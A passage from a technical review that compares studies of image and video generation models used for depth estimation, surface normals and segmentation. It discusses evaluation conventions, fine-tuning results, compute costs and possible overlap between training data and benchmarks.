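The fit converts all three maps to exactly 2, 3, 4 and 6 metres, with $a = -5$ and $b = 6.5$ for the high-contrast map and $a = -20$ and $b = 14$ for the pale one. In the reversed map, near objects are dark instead of bright as instructed, but a positive scale ($a = 5$, $b = 1.5$) corrects this. Affine alignment can therefore correct poor contrast, the wrong overall brightness and even reversed polarity, but it cannot correct the order of the objects. If an editor made the door brighter than the chair and left the table in between, no choice of $a$ and $b$ would put all four objects at the right distance.

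To get a mask, Di and colleagues name the target and ask the model to make it pure white and everything else pure black. The output is rarely pure black and white, so a program chooses a brightness cut-off using Otsu's method, which splits the pixels into the two most distinct groups. Suppose a picture has eight pixels and the object covers four. On a scale from 0 to 255, the model paints the object's pixels 250, 240, 190 and 40, and the background pixels 30, 15, 10 and 10. The cut-off falls between 40 and 190, so the mask contains three of the object's four pixels and no background. The IoU is the shared area divided by the combined area, which is 3/4, or 0.75. A fixed cut-off of 225 would lose another pixel and give 0.50. Real masks are less sensitive to how they are decoded. When Di and colleagues compared four decoding rules on the outputs of Google's closed generator Nano Banana 2, the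 average score varied by only 1.5 points.

If there are several classes, the prompt gives each one a colour, such as red for the road and white for cars. The program assigns every pixel to the nearest listed colour, so a muddy red still counts as road. But if the editor outlines a car perfectly and paints it blue, the whole car counts as a mistake.

### Depth

Liu and colleagues found that the models gave useful estimates of relative depth indoors. On NYUv2, a benchmark with 654 test photographs of rooms, delta-1 was 0.822 for LongCat, 0.756 for Qwen and 0.597 for FireRed. On the indoor part of another benchmark, DIODE, all three scored above 0.80, and Qwen was best with 0.868. Outdoors, none scored above 0.548. Vision Banana, the fine-tuned Google model in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, scored 0.948 on a harder version of the NYUv2 test, which measures depth in real units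 with no alignment.

Poor perception may not be the only reason for the low outdoor scores. The prompt specifies which objects should be bright, but not how quickly brightness should fall with distance. Specialists such as MiDaS and Depth Anything output inverse depth, also called disparity, in which doubling the distance halves the value. If an editor paints its greys on that curve, a straight-line fit to distance misreads them. Here are four made-up points in a street:

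| True depth | Painted brightness | Depth recovered by a fit to inverse depth | Depth recovered by a fit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.000 | 5 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 m | 0.500 | 10 m | 17.7 m |
| 20 m | 0.250 | 20 m | 26.1 m |
| 40 m | 0.125 | 40 m | 30.3 m |

For the same picture, every point passes the delta-1 test when the fit is to inverse depth, but none passes when the fit is to distance.

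Yang and colleagues scored two of the editors both ways, and the largest differences were on KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars:

| Editor and benchmark | delta-1, fit to distance | delta-1, fit to inverse depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NYUv2 | 0.792 | 0.927 |
| Qwen, DIODE indoor | 0.872 | 0.938 |
| Qwen, KITTI | 0.413 | 0.901 |
| LongCat, NYUv2 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| LongCat, DIODE indoor | 0.825 | 0.849 |
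| LongCat, KITTI | 0.454 | 0.849 |

On KITTI, Qwen's greys track inverse depth well (a score of 0.901), but reading them as plain distances gives large errors (0.413). Fitting the greys to distance instead of inverse depth can also change how models rank. On NYUv2, LongCat is ahead with one fit and Qwen with the other.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Di and colleagues report an average relative error (AbsRel) of 0.056 for Qwen on NYUv2, about a third of the 0.176 that Liu and colleagues measured for the same version of the editor. The ProbeGen paper gives a formula for fitting to true depth, but its results look like fits to inverse depth. The paper reports a KITTI error of 0.089 for Qwen, which is close to the 0.093 that Yang and colleagues got with inverse depth and far below the 0.329 they got with distance.

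It is also unclear whether Qwen can beat a specialist depth model on street scenes. In ProbeGen, Qwen had a lower error on KITTI than Depth Anything V2, which scored 0.103. But Yang and colleagues quote a published error of 0.074 for Depth Anything V2, which is lower than Qwen's. On NYUv2, Depth Anything V2 has the lower error in both studies.

Qwen estimated depth far more accurately than any other generator in ProbeGen on both NYUv2 and KITTI. Nano Banana Pro had errors of 0.123 and 0.177, about twice Qwen's. FLUX.2 [dev] did not produce a valid depth map.

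### Surface direction

A surface normal's coordinates run from −1 to 1 and colour values from 0 to 1, so the colour code rescales them:

$$\text{RGB} = \frac{\mathbf{n} + 1}{2}$$

A wall facing the camera has $\mathbf{n} = (0, 0, 1)$ and comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 1), a pale blue. Unfortunately, there is more than one convention for the axes. If the editor's vertical axis points up and the benchmark's points down, a perfectly painted floor has an error of 180 degrees. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by trying all 48 ways of ordering and flipping the axes on five labelled pictures and keeping the best one for each editor. They then scored the 654 NYUv2 photographs, with these results:

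| Model | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| FireRed, prompted | 17.69° | 11.10° |
| Qwen, prompted | 20.51° | 13.93° |
| LongCat, prompted | 67.86° | 64.29° |
| Vision Banana, fine-tuned | 17.78° | 8.88° |
| Marigold, fine-tuned | 20.86° | 11.13° |

This test is not quite prompt-only, because it uses five labelled pictures to choose one of 48 fixed rules. But that choice cannot add structure that a picture lacks. LongCat had the same help and was still off by 68 degrees on average, often because it painted a stylised picture instead of a surface-normal map.

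Liu and colleagues describe FireRed as matching Vision Banana, which is true of its mean error, but its median error is more than two degrees larger. A few very bad pixels can raise the mean a lot. Errors of 5, 6, 9, 10 and 60 degrees have a mean of 18 and a median of 9, while errors of 8, 10, 11, 20 and 40 have a mean of 17.8 and a median of 11. Vision Banana's errors resemble the first set. It is more accurate on a typical pixel, but its worst errors must be larger or more common than FireRed's.

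Yang and colleagues repeated the FireRed test and got almost the same result, a mean error of 17.73 degrees and a median of 10.99. They also compared FireRed with DSINE, a specialist model for surface normals. DSINE had a lower mean error on NYUv2 (16.4) and on a second indoor benchmark, iBims-1 (17.1 against 18.62). FireRed's mean error was slightly lower on DIODE's indoor pictures (17.25 against 18.45).

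Di and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of the generators they tested could estimate normals reliably, and that even plausible-looking maps were "entirely inaccurate". Their results differ partly because they did not test FireRed. However, they did test Qwen, which had a mean error of about 20 degrees in the other two studies.

The prompts also differed. Di and colleagues told the models to put the X, Y and Z coordinates into the three channels, while Liu and colleagues described the usual colours in words, such as light green for surfaces that face up. The ProbeGen paper also mentions no search for the right axes, and without one, a good map in the wrong convention would look plausible but score very badly. This is probably the main reason for the disagreement over Qwen. Di and colleagues suggest that the models may not have followed the colour code, but they give no error figures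 for normals, so readers cannot check this.

### Segmentation

Qwen, the best of the three editors in Liu and colleagues' segmentation test, scored only 25.7% mIoU on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street photographs with 19 classes. FireRed scored 20.5% and LongCat 17.1%, compared with 69.9% for Vision Banana. Each prompt named only the classes present in the picture, so an editor had to find a bus, for example, but did not have to work out whether there was one.

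When Liu and colleagues merged the classes into seven broad categories, such as vehicles and buildings, Qwen's score rose to 49.5%. They take this to mean that editing models capture the broad layout of a scene better than its details. But they also changed the prompt to ask for flat, solid colours with no textures or gradients, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

Di and colleagues tested segmentation from phrases. RefCOCOg has direct descriptions of objects in photographs. ReasonSeg has indirect ones, such as "the source of the dairy we eat" for a cow. DRAM consists of paintings and Manga109 of Japanese comics. The table gives gIoU in per cent:

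| Model | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg | DRAM | Manga109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], open generator | 30.9 | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, open generator | 32.0 | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-Image-2, closed generator | 37.9 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| Nano Banana 2, closed generator | 70.7 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 |
| SAM 3 guided by Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.3 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok, specialist | 77.6 | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 |

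Di and colleagues conclude that generators are often better than specialists at complex descriptions and unfamiliar styles, but their evidence comes almost entirely from closed models. Nano Banana 2 beat both specialists on ReasonSeg, paintings and comics, whereas the open generators lost to both on every benchmark in the table. SAMTok's lead on RefCOCOg is unsurprising because it had trained on that dataset. The tested version of FLUX.2 [dev] was compressed to four bits per weight, which may have reduced its accuracy.

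The low scores for open models are partly due to asking for black-and-white masks. Yang and colleagues instead asked the editors to cover the object in solid red and leave everything else unchanged, then compared the output with the original photograph and kept the largest connected area that had changed. With this method, Qwen's per-image average on RefCOCOg was 45.3%, compared with 32.0% in ProbeGen. The two studies used different samples of the benchmark, so the gap is only a rough measure of the method's effect. Still, painting over one object is much closer to an editor's normal work than replacing the entire picture with a mask.

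Yang and colleagues also found that the editors usually painted a mask even when the queried object was not in the picture, a weakness that most of these benchmarks do not test for. They used SA-Co/Gold, which includes queries for absent objects. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection of absence, Qwen scored 0.04 and SAM 3 scored 0.76. A user searching a large archive for a rare object with one of these editors would get a false match in most pictures.

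### Counting, separate objects and drawing from maps

Di and colleagues tested counting by having the models paint a small red dot on every instance of an object, then using a program to count the new dots. Neither open generator produced a usable picture. Nano Banana 2 was off by 7.3 objects on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered with a number instead of painting dots, was off by 4.4.

Open editors can sometimes separate individual objects, but not well. Yang and colleagues asked them to paint each object of a class as a white blob and told them how many to expect. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Qwen had an average precision of 16.3%, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. Mask R-CNN, a specialist model from 2017, scores 63.5% without being told what the image contains.

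The same study ran the tasks in reverse and had the editors draw a photograph from a depth map, a segmentation map or an edge sketch. Yang and colleagues then ran a specialist model on each new photograph and compared its output with the original map. All three editors followed the layout of segmentation maps from ADE20K, a scene benchmark, scoring about 46% mIoU, slightly ahead of the 43.6% for ControlNet++, a system trained for this purpose. That comparison is uneven because the editors also received new, richer captions. With edge sketches, Qwen scored 14.9, far below ControlNet++ at 37.0. Qwen did use the sketch, since it scored only 6.8 with a caption alone and 7.8 with a written description of the edges.

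### Speed and memory

An open generator needs far more time and memory to make a depth map than a specialised depth model does. Di and colleagues timed the models on an NVIDIA H800, a data-centre graphics card. Qwen-Image-Edit produced 1.5 depth maps a minute and needed 62 GB of memory. Depth Anything V2, a specialised model, produced 828 a minute, about 550 times as many, and needed 3.5 GB.

For segmentation, the gap in speed and memory use between generators and specialists depends on the specialist. SAMTok processed 54 pictures a minute with 19 GB of memory, while the compressed FLUX.2 [dev] processed 1.2 with 39 GB. But SAM 3 guided by the 32-billion-parameter language model processed only 2.1 a minute and used 73 GB, more than either open generator. This system was less than twice as fast as FLUX.2 [dev], so Di and colleagues' general statement that generators are 10 to 1,000 times slower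 than specialists does not hold for it.

### How much had the models practised?

Liu and colleagues write that their image editors had received no depth supervision, and Yang and colleagues say the same of both editors in their depth test. This is probably wrong for Qwen. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes depth training as part of the model's multi-task training, together with editing and drawing objects from new viewpoints, and its showcase includes detection, segmentation and depth. Di and colleagues noticed the depth training and treat Qwen's scores as a nearly supervised reference point, not as evidence that generation alone had taught it geometry.

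It is hard to establish exactly how much practice Qwen's model had. The depth table in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* comes from a separate round of fine-tuning in which Depth Pro, a specialist model, supplied the answers, so its scores don't measure what the multi-task model could do. The report also dates from August 2025, whereas Liu and colleagues' study and ProbeGen used version 2511 of the editor, whose number suggests November. Di and colleagues write as if the report described that version's training data, which it could not have done. Qwen presents the original Qwen-Image-Edit as an extension of Qwen-Image, so the later version may well have inherited the depth training, but this is an inference.

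Qwen's prompt-only depth error on NYUv2 was 0.056 in ProbeGen, and the separately fine-tuned model's was 0.055. On KITTI, the errors were 0.089 and 0.078. Even allowing for differences in samples and alignment, an editor with no depth training would be unlikely to come so close to a fine-tuned version of its own base model.

Testing several models should help, because they are unlikely to have all been trained on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues describe their three editors as independently trained, but two of them, FireRed and Qwen's editor, share a 20-billion-parameter base, Qwen-Image. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes FireRed as built on an open text-to-image model, citing Qwen-Image. FireRed's developers confirmed this on Hugging Face, adding that they had started from the text-to-image model and not from Qwen's editor.

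This matters most for surface normals, where FireRed and Qwen succeeded and LongCat, the only one with a different base, failed. The published successes are therefore evidence about only one family of models. FireRed may not have inherited any depth training, since the Qwen report describes the multi-task model as an extension of the text-to-image one. FireRed's depth scores, the lowest of the three, are consistent with this. If it inherited none, its normals are the best sign in these studies of an ability that nobody deliberately taught, although the description of its training data is too general to rule out normal maps.

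LongCat provides the most independent evidence on depth. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), Meituan built the editor on its own generator and gathered editing examples from open datasets, other models' outputs, video frames and web documents. The report mentions object changes, new backgrounds and styles, but no depth maps. LongCat is not fully independent of Qwen, however, because both editors pass the photograph to Qwen2.5-VL, which may do some of the perception. Hiding the photograph from Qwen2.5-VL while leaving the rest of the editor unchanged would help test this, but none of the three studies did so.

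Exposure to a task is also a matter of degree. An editor that responds correctly to the words "depth map" has almost certainly seen depth maps in training, since they are common on web pages about computer vision. Those pictures teach a model what a depth map looks like, but it learns how to make one from photographs paired with their depth maps. Yang and colleagues concede that the editors' web-scale data may include masks and depth maps, probably as a very small share. The KITTI results suggest that it does include depth maps. The grey values in Qwen's and LongCat's outputs both tracked inverse depth much better than distance, although the prompt asked only for bright foregrounds and dark backgrounds. Popular specialist models use inverse depth by convention, so the editors probably learned it from examples.

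Open models show the least evidence of ability on the tests that best rule out practice during training. Di and colleagues argue that few training sets can contain many masks for comics or paintings, so success on those pictures is harder to explain by practice. This is a good argument for Nano Banana 2, but the open generators scored at most 13% on comics. Their scores of about 50% on paintings are more encouraging but hard to interpret, because ProbeGen does not include a trivial baseline such as marking the entire picture. Arbitrary colour codes like the one in Liu and colleagues' Cityscapes prompts are also unlikely to match anything in the training data, and the open editors did poorly with those too.

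An audit of the training data would be more decisive. FireRed's developers have already run automatic filters over 1.6 billion samples to remove duplicates, watermarks and machine-made pictures, and they could search for depth and normal maps in a similar way. But outsiders can't do this search, because the FireRed and LongCat reports give only the data's categories and sources. An audit of FireRed's data would also miss whatever Qwen-Image had learned before FireRed's developers began.

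### Perception, alignment or format?

A model can understand a scene and still score badly because, as Di and colleagues point out, it must also keep its output aligned with the photograph and use the requested format. OpenAI's older GPT-Image-1 and 1.5, for instance, used the right format but redrew the scene, moving objects from their original positions. ByteDance's Seedream models often returned a stylised copy of the photograph instead of a mask.

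Changing the prompt can reveal that a model scored poorly because of its output format. When Di and colleagues told Qwen only to segment an object, it scored 11.6% on 100 RefCOCOg pictures. Adding a sentence that asked for a white object on a black background raised the score to 36.3%. That sentence gave no clue about where the object was, so Qwen must have been able to find many of the objects it had failed to mark. A longer prompt about sharp edges did not help further. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77% with the short prompt and nearly the same with the longer ones.

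Yang and colleagues' test of human poses separates errors of alignment from errors of perception. The editing models repainted a person as a stick figure, and a program located the joints. Only 6% of Qwen's joints were within the allowed distance of their true positions, which was 5% of the size of the box around the person. After the program shifted and resized each stick figure to fit the true one, 23.5% were. Widening the allowance to 20% raised the score to 77.4%, compared with 98.4% for the specialist ViTPose. Qwen therefore captured the rough pose much more often than the first score suggests, but was imprecise even after the correction. Small shifts like these do less damage to a depth map, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

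The decoding rule can also cause errors. In another test, Yang and colleagues had the editors paint each class in one colour and treated every connected patch as a separate object. Qwen scored 22.4 on Cityscapes for background such as road and sky, and 1.5 for countable things such as cars and people. But two cars that overlap in the picture are painted the same colour and form a single patch, however clearly the editor distinguished them. The score of 1.5 is therefore a poor measure of whether Qwen can tell cars apart.

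Di and colleagues also tried four other open-weight models: BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Lance, which combine image understanding with generation, and UNO, a variant of FLUX. None produced a usable mask, depth map or set of dots with any of the prompts. They returned the photograph almost unchanged or with something like a colour filter over it. Di and colleagues attribute this to a failure to follow instructions and expect light fine-tuning to fix it, but prompting alone cannot show whether they are right.

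## How much more appears after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches a generator what a mask or depth map should look like, which removes many of the format errors in prompted answers. It may also make the model better at interpreting scenes. Either change would raise the score. In 2026, several groups got large gains from fine-tuning open-weight generators, but they disagree about what the gains mean.

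### Vision Banana and the claim that tuning unlocks an ability

Google's Vision Banana, from April 2026, prompted much of this work. Its developers continued training Nano Banana Pro, a closed image generator, on its original data with a small share of perception examples mixed in. Each perception example has a picture, an instruction and the correct answer as an image. In-house models labelled web pictures for the segmentation examples, and rendering software supplied exact depths and surface directions for computer-generated scenes. The developers left the benchmarks' training data out of the mixture, so the benchmarks are held-out-dataset tests.

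| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the benchmark's data |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 69.9 | SAM 3, 65.2 |
| RefCOCOg, cIoU | 73.8 | SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.4 |
| ReasonSeg, gIoU | 79.3 | SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.0 |
| SA-Co/Gold, cgF1 | 47.5 | OWLv2, 24.6 |
| Metric depth, delta-1 over four benchmarks | 0.929 | Depth Anything 3, 0.918 |
| Surface normals, mean error over four benchmarks | 18.9° | Lotus-2, 19.6° (an exception, since it trained on data from one of the four) |

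The cgF1 score multiplies mask quality by how reliably the system detects whether the object is in the picture. Vision Banana used Gemini models in two of these tests. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each indirect description into a direct one, and on SA-Co/Gold, a smaller Gemini model checked whether there was anything to segment. SAM 3 scores 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold, but Meta trained it on data from the same collection.

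The depth result is in metres, with no alignment. To make this possible, the developers gave every distance $d$ its own colour. They first squeezed the distance into a number between 0 and 1,

$$u = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

and then used $u$ as a position on a path that runs along the edges of the colour cube from black to white. An object 1 metre away has $u = 0.17$, one at 10 metres has 0.75 and one at 40 metres has 0.96. Half of the path covers the first 4.1 metres, where precision matters most to a robot. The results were weaker on nuScenes, a set of street scenes outside the four-benchmark average. Vision Banana's delta-1 there was 0.643, compared with 0.840 for the specialist UniK3D.

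The tuning did little harm to the model's image generation. Human raters preferred Vision Banana to the original in 53.5% of text-to-image comparisons and 47.8% of editing comparisons. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* cites these results and the light tuning as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro "already possessed internal representations for visual understanding" and that the tuning only had to unlock them.

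Nobody outside Google can check how light the tuning was. The paper describes the share of vision data as very low but doesn't give the exact figure or the number of examples, and a small share of a long training run can still be millions of pictures. Also, if a good segmentation model labelled the web pictures, the generator may have learned some of that model's skill from the labels.

### Two open versions

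Two groups published open versions in November 2026 under almost the same name. In *Open Vision Banana V*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2 Klein, a pair of small open-weight relatives of FLUX.2 [dev] with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They retrained every weight in the denoiser and left the text encoder and autoencoder fixed. They trained each size on two mixtures, one with 2.1 million pairs from public datasets that excludes the benchmarks' data, and one with 3.8 million pairs that includes the training portions of several benchmarks.

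In the other project, *Open Vision Banana*, Xu Lin and colleagues used Qwen-Image-2.1. They kept its 7-billion-parameter denoiser fixed and trained a single adapter on about 1.1 million examples of depth estimation, three kinds of segmentation and ordinary editing.

| Model | Cityscapes, mIoU | RefCOCOg, cIoU | ReasonSeg, gIoU | SA-Co/Gold, cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana | 69.9 | 73.8 | 79.3 | 47.5 |
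| FLUX.2 Klein 9B, 2.1 million pairs | 65.6 (73.9 with 20 passes) | 57.4 | 67.1 | 36.0 (37.4 with 11 passes) |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, 3.8 million pairs | 69.2 (76.4 with 20 passes) | 65.6 | 74.6 | 34.8 (35.9 with 11 passes) |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 with adapter | 35.5 | 51.8 | 43.1 | – |

The Qwen row is for a checkpoint that balances the tasks. Its ReasonSeg score is not comparable with the others because Lin and colleagues gave Qwen the original queries, while a language model rewrote the queries for the other models.

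Jadon and colleagues combined 20 attempts at each photograph to get the 73.9 on Cityscapes that they present as a win over the closed model. With one attempt, the 9B model scores 65.6, about the same as SAM 3. Their smaller mixture also includes several other collections of labelled street scenes, among them BDD100K, ACDC and Mapillary Vistas, so the model had trained on similar scenes, though not on the Cityscapes photographs themselves. (Google's undisclosed data may have included street scenes too.) The released models average several late checkpoints. The researchers chose these by their benchmark scores, which inflates the results slightly. For the 9B model, the gain over the last checkpoint was at most one point on any perception task.

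Fine-tuning gave mixed results on geometry. After affine alignment in inverse depth, the 9B model trained on the smaller mixture has a delta-1 of 0.974 on NYUv2, close to the best depth specialists. Its mean error for surface normals is 19.85 degrees, slightly worse than FireRed's with a prompt alone. The larger mixture, which adds NYUv2's own training images and other data, reduced that error to 13.51 degrees but lowered delta-1 on KITTI's street scenes from 0.953 to 0.832.

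The computing cost is modest. The 4B run on the larger mixture took about 73 hours on 16 NVIDIA GH200 processors, and the 9B run took 79 hours on 32:

$$73 \times 16 = 1{,}168 \text{ GPU-hours}, \qquad 79 \times 32 = 2{,}528 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At an assumed rental price of \$3 per GPU-hour, that is about \$3,500 and \$7,600. Finding the training recipe cost more, since each trial run for segmentation took about 370 GPU-hours. But Jadon and colleagues released the data pipeline, the code and the tuned weights, so a user who only wants the tuned model pays nothing for training.

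After fine-tuning, the models lost almost none of their editing ability on the main editing test. Text-to-image generation got slightly worse. An automatic score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.791 to 0.741 for the 4B model and from 0.812 to 0.782 for the 9B model, both trained on the smaller mixture.

### Right outline, wrong colour

The extra passes on Cityscapes use a method that Jadon and colleagues call legend ensembling. The legend is the part of the prompt that assigns a colour to each class. For each pass the program draws a new legend at random, has the model paint the whole picture again, and translates the colours back into classes. Every pixel then gets the class with the most votes. For one pixel on the side of a car, three passes might go like this:

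| Pass | Colour for "car" | Colour for "bus" | Colour painted | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Red | Car |
| 2 | Green | Red | Red | Bus |
| 3 | Yellow | Green | Yellow | Car |

In the second pass, the model outlined the car but gave it the colour of another class. Such errors depend on the legend, so they vary from pass to pass while the right answer recurs. Voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes under every legend.

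The 9B model's score on Cityscapes levels off at about 74 after 10 to 15 passes. Rare and thin classes gain the most, and the score for trains rises by 34.4 points. Disagreement between passes also signals likely errors. Fewer than nine in ten passes agree on only 6% of pixels, but those pixels contain 58% of all errors. Each photograph takes 20 pictures of 28 denoising steps each, or 560 steps in total.

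Long legends are a particular problem. With the 80 object classes of COCO, the model scores 38.7 in one pass and 53.0 after 90 passes. Each pass needs three pictures because the classes do not fit into one prompt. Jadon and colleagues got a larger gain by using a vision-language model to identify the classes in each photograph and listing only those, which raised the average single-pass score to 62.2.

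One test measured how much of the error lay in the colours by assigning each connected patch in the 9B model's output the true class of most of its pixels. This raised the single-pass score on Cityscapes from 65.4 to 85.9. Early in training, the same correction raised the score from 51.1 to 83.6. The model seems to have drawn good outlines long before it reliably matched colours to classes.

However, this correction inflates the scores of fragmented predictions, because a small fragment rarely overlaps two objects. A picture in which every pixel formed its own patch would score 100. The early checkpoint had also gone through 2.4 million training examples (12,500 updates of 192 each), and the researchers give no corrected score for the untuned model.

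Another experiment confirms that the model learns the link between colours and classes during tuning. Jadon and colleagues trained one version keeping each class's colour fixed throughout. It scored 53.9 on Cityscapes with those colours and 7.1 with new ones. It had memorised that cars are blue, say, and made little use of the legend.

### Relative and absolute depth

Lin and colleagues encoded metres as colours the same way Google did, but their model is far from matching Google's closed one. Most of the shortfall comes from errors in overall scale. Suppose a chair, a table and a door are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, and the decoded picture puts them at 3, 4.5 and 6. Every distance is 1.5 times too large, so all three fail the delta-1 test. Median alignment corrects all three exactly by multiplying the whole map by the true median divided by the predicted median (here 3/4.5). Unlike affine alignment,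 it cannot add an offset.

The table shows delta-1 for the final checkpoint of their better depth run:

| Benchmark | Qwen-Image-2.1 with adapter, unaligned | The same, median-aligned | Vision Banana, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 0.497 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| ETH3D | 0.225 | 0.974 | 0.935 |
| DIODE indoor | 0.353 | 0.926 | 0.917 |

The aligned scores were calculated using the true depths and Vision Banana's were not, so the two models are not equally good. But the predicted layout of the scene is mostly right, and one wrong number per picture accounts for most of the remaining error.

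The scale also changes with the random noise from which generation starts. Using an earlier, depth-heavy version of the adapter, Lin and colleagues generated ten depth maps of each photograph and combined their medians. This raised unaligned delta-1 on NYUv2 from 0.348 to 0.516 with no further training. The gain shows that the scale error was not just a constant overestimate, which combining maps would not have corrected.

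Occasionally a single map is badly wrong because the colour code is very sensitive near white. A value of $u = 0.99$ means 90 metres and 0.9999 means 990 metres, but the two colours look the same to a person. On DIODE's indoor pictures, a few such maps raised the average relative error to 687. Combining ten maps reduced it to 0.377.

*Open Vision Banana* concludes that geometry is learned early and scale is not, because aligned delta-1 on NYUv2 stayed between 0.886 and 0.933 at every checkpoint. But the score was already 0.873 before the main runs began. Those runs started from a blend of two earlier rounds of tuning, one of them mostly on depth, rather than from the released Qwen model. Qwen-Image's developers had also trained the original model on depth. The runs therefore show that relative depth is stable under further tuning, but not how fast a generator without earlier depth training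 would learn it.

### How much of the model has to change

With a single adapter, gains on one task came with losses on another. In the run behind the depth table, unaligned delta-1 on NYUv2 rose from 0.111 after 10,000 updates to 0.485 after 100,000, while Cityscapes fell from 36.2% to 29.3%. Lin and colleagues also compared seven shorter runs that shared a different, earlier starting point and varied the mixture of tasks and other settings. None improved depth and every kind of segmentation at once. A run with 75% depth examples gained 0.214 on NYUv2 but lost 7.4 points on RefCOCOg, and a run trained only on segmentation had the best RefCOCOg score of the seven and the worst depth score. Averaging the weights of different checkpoints changed the balance between tasks but did not remove the trade-off.

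Training all the weights did not help them either. In their one attempt, the RefCOCOg score fell from 49.8% to 24.1%, whereas an adapter trained on the same tasks kept it at 48.9%. By contrast, Jadon and colleagues found that retraining the full denoiser of FLUX.2 Klein gave the best or second-best result on every task except editing. The two groups used different base models and different training mixtures. In the FLUX runs that compared these options, 40% of the examples were ordinary generation, editing or copying, compared with 10% in the failed Qwen run. A single failed run is weak evidence that full fine-tuning damages Qwen in general.

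The two projects agree more closely on what an adapter can do. On the 4B FLUX model, adapters matched full fine-tuning for depth, surface normals and editing, but fell about 12 points short on semantic segmentation. This fits the Qwen results, which were good for relative depth and poor on Cityscapes. Jadon and colleagues also retrained only the last four of the 9B model's 24 main blocks. This gave a delta-1 of 0.853, averaged over NYUv2 and KITTI, compared with 0.951 for the full denoiser. Cityscapes reached only 4.5%, compared with 26.0%, in runs where half of the perception training was on geometry. Relative depth seems to need the least change to the network.

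A developer who monitors only the training loss could miss these problems. Lin and colleagues measured the loss on held-out examples and compared it with the Cityscapes score across checkpoints. In both long runs, checkpoints with lower loss had worse segmentation, with rank correlations of about −0.9. The loss averages squared errors over the whole compressed picture, so a small region in the wrong colour adds little to it. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have been a mistake, although the correlation does not prove that a falling loss causes worse segmentation, since the loss and the segmentation scores both fell steadily during training.

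### A video generator in one pass

The open image models still generate their answers step by step. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Wan 2.1, Alibaba's open-weight video generator, into GenCeption, which makes one pass through the denoiser instead of taking Wan's 50 steps.

Flow matching makes the conversion fairly simple. The network has learned to predict $\varepsilon - z$, the noise minus the clean video, and so its output with the sign reversed points towards a clean video. Wang and colleagues give it the compressed input video $z$ with no noise added, set the noise level to zero, and train it to minimise

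$$\lVert -v_\theta(z, 0, c) - z_{\text{answer}} \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is an instruction such as a request for depth, and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the compressed video of the right answer. Wan's own decoder turns the output into pixels. The 14-billion-parameter version processes 81 frames in about 10 seconds on one of Google's TPU chips, and the denoiser accounts for half of that. Because there is no random noise, the same video always gives the same answer.

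The core training data are 7,500 computer-made videos of people. The researchers animated 800 scanned figures with 200 recorded movements and placed them in varied surroundings. They added about 580 synthetic videos from other collections for depth estimation, and real footage for segmenting objects from descriptions. Training took 15,000 updates of 64 examples each on 256 TPUs.

The table compares a leading specialist model with versions of the 14B model trained for one task or for several. J&F is the average of two scores, one for a mask's overlap with the true mask and one for the accuracy of its outline.

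| Test | Single task | Several tasks | Specialist | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, Sintel (AbsRel) | 0.130 | 0.156 | VGGT-Ω, 0.145 | Lower |
| Depth, KITTI (AbsRel) | 0.048 | 0.048 | VGGT-Ω, 0.041 | Lower |
| Depth, ETH3D (AbsRel) | 0.037 | 0.044 | VGGT-Ω, 0.016 | Lower |
| Normals, Sintel (mean error) | 29.7° | 29.3° | Lotus-2, 30.3° | Lower |
| Camera rotation error, Sintel | 0.464 | 0.485 | D4RT, 0.126 | Lower |
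| Segmentation from descriptions, Ref-DAVIS (J&F) | 76.4 | 75.8 | VoCap, 75.1 | Higher |
| Segmentation from descriptions, MeViS (J&F) | 70.0 | 69.0 | ReferEverything, 60.3 | Higher |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a video generator trained on a few thousand extra videos is competitive with the best specialist models on most benchmarks. They write at one point that it sets new records on all of them, but their own table shows that it doesn't for depth on KITTI and ETH3D or for camera rotation.

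GenCeption's largest lead is on MeViS, but the paper lists that dataset as both training data and a benchmark, despite stating that the model never trained on any training set that comes with an evaluation benchmark. The test clips may well be separate from the clips GenCeption was trained on, but they come from the same collection. Ref-DAVIS does not have this overlap, and the lead there is about one point. The depth training also included Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated recreation of KITTI's streets.

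Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two kinds of video model that learn without generating, V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, on the same 7,500 videos. The scores are averages over the three depth benchmarks.

| Starting model | Parameters | AbsRel | delta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 | 0.522 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 | 0.669 |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 0.122 | 0.858 |
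| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 0.093 | 0.907 |

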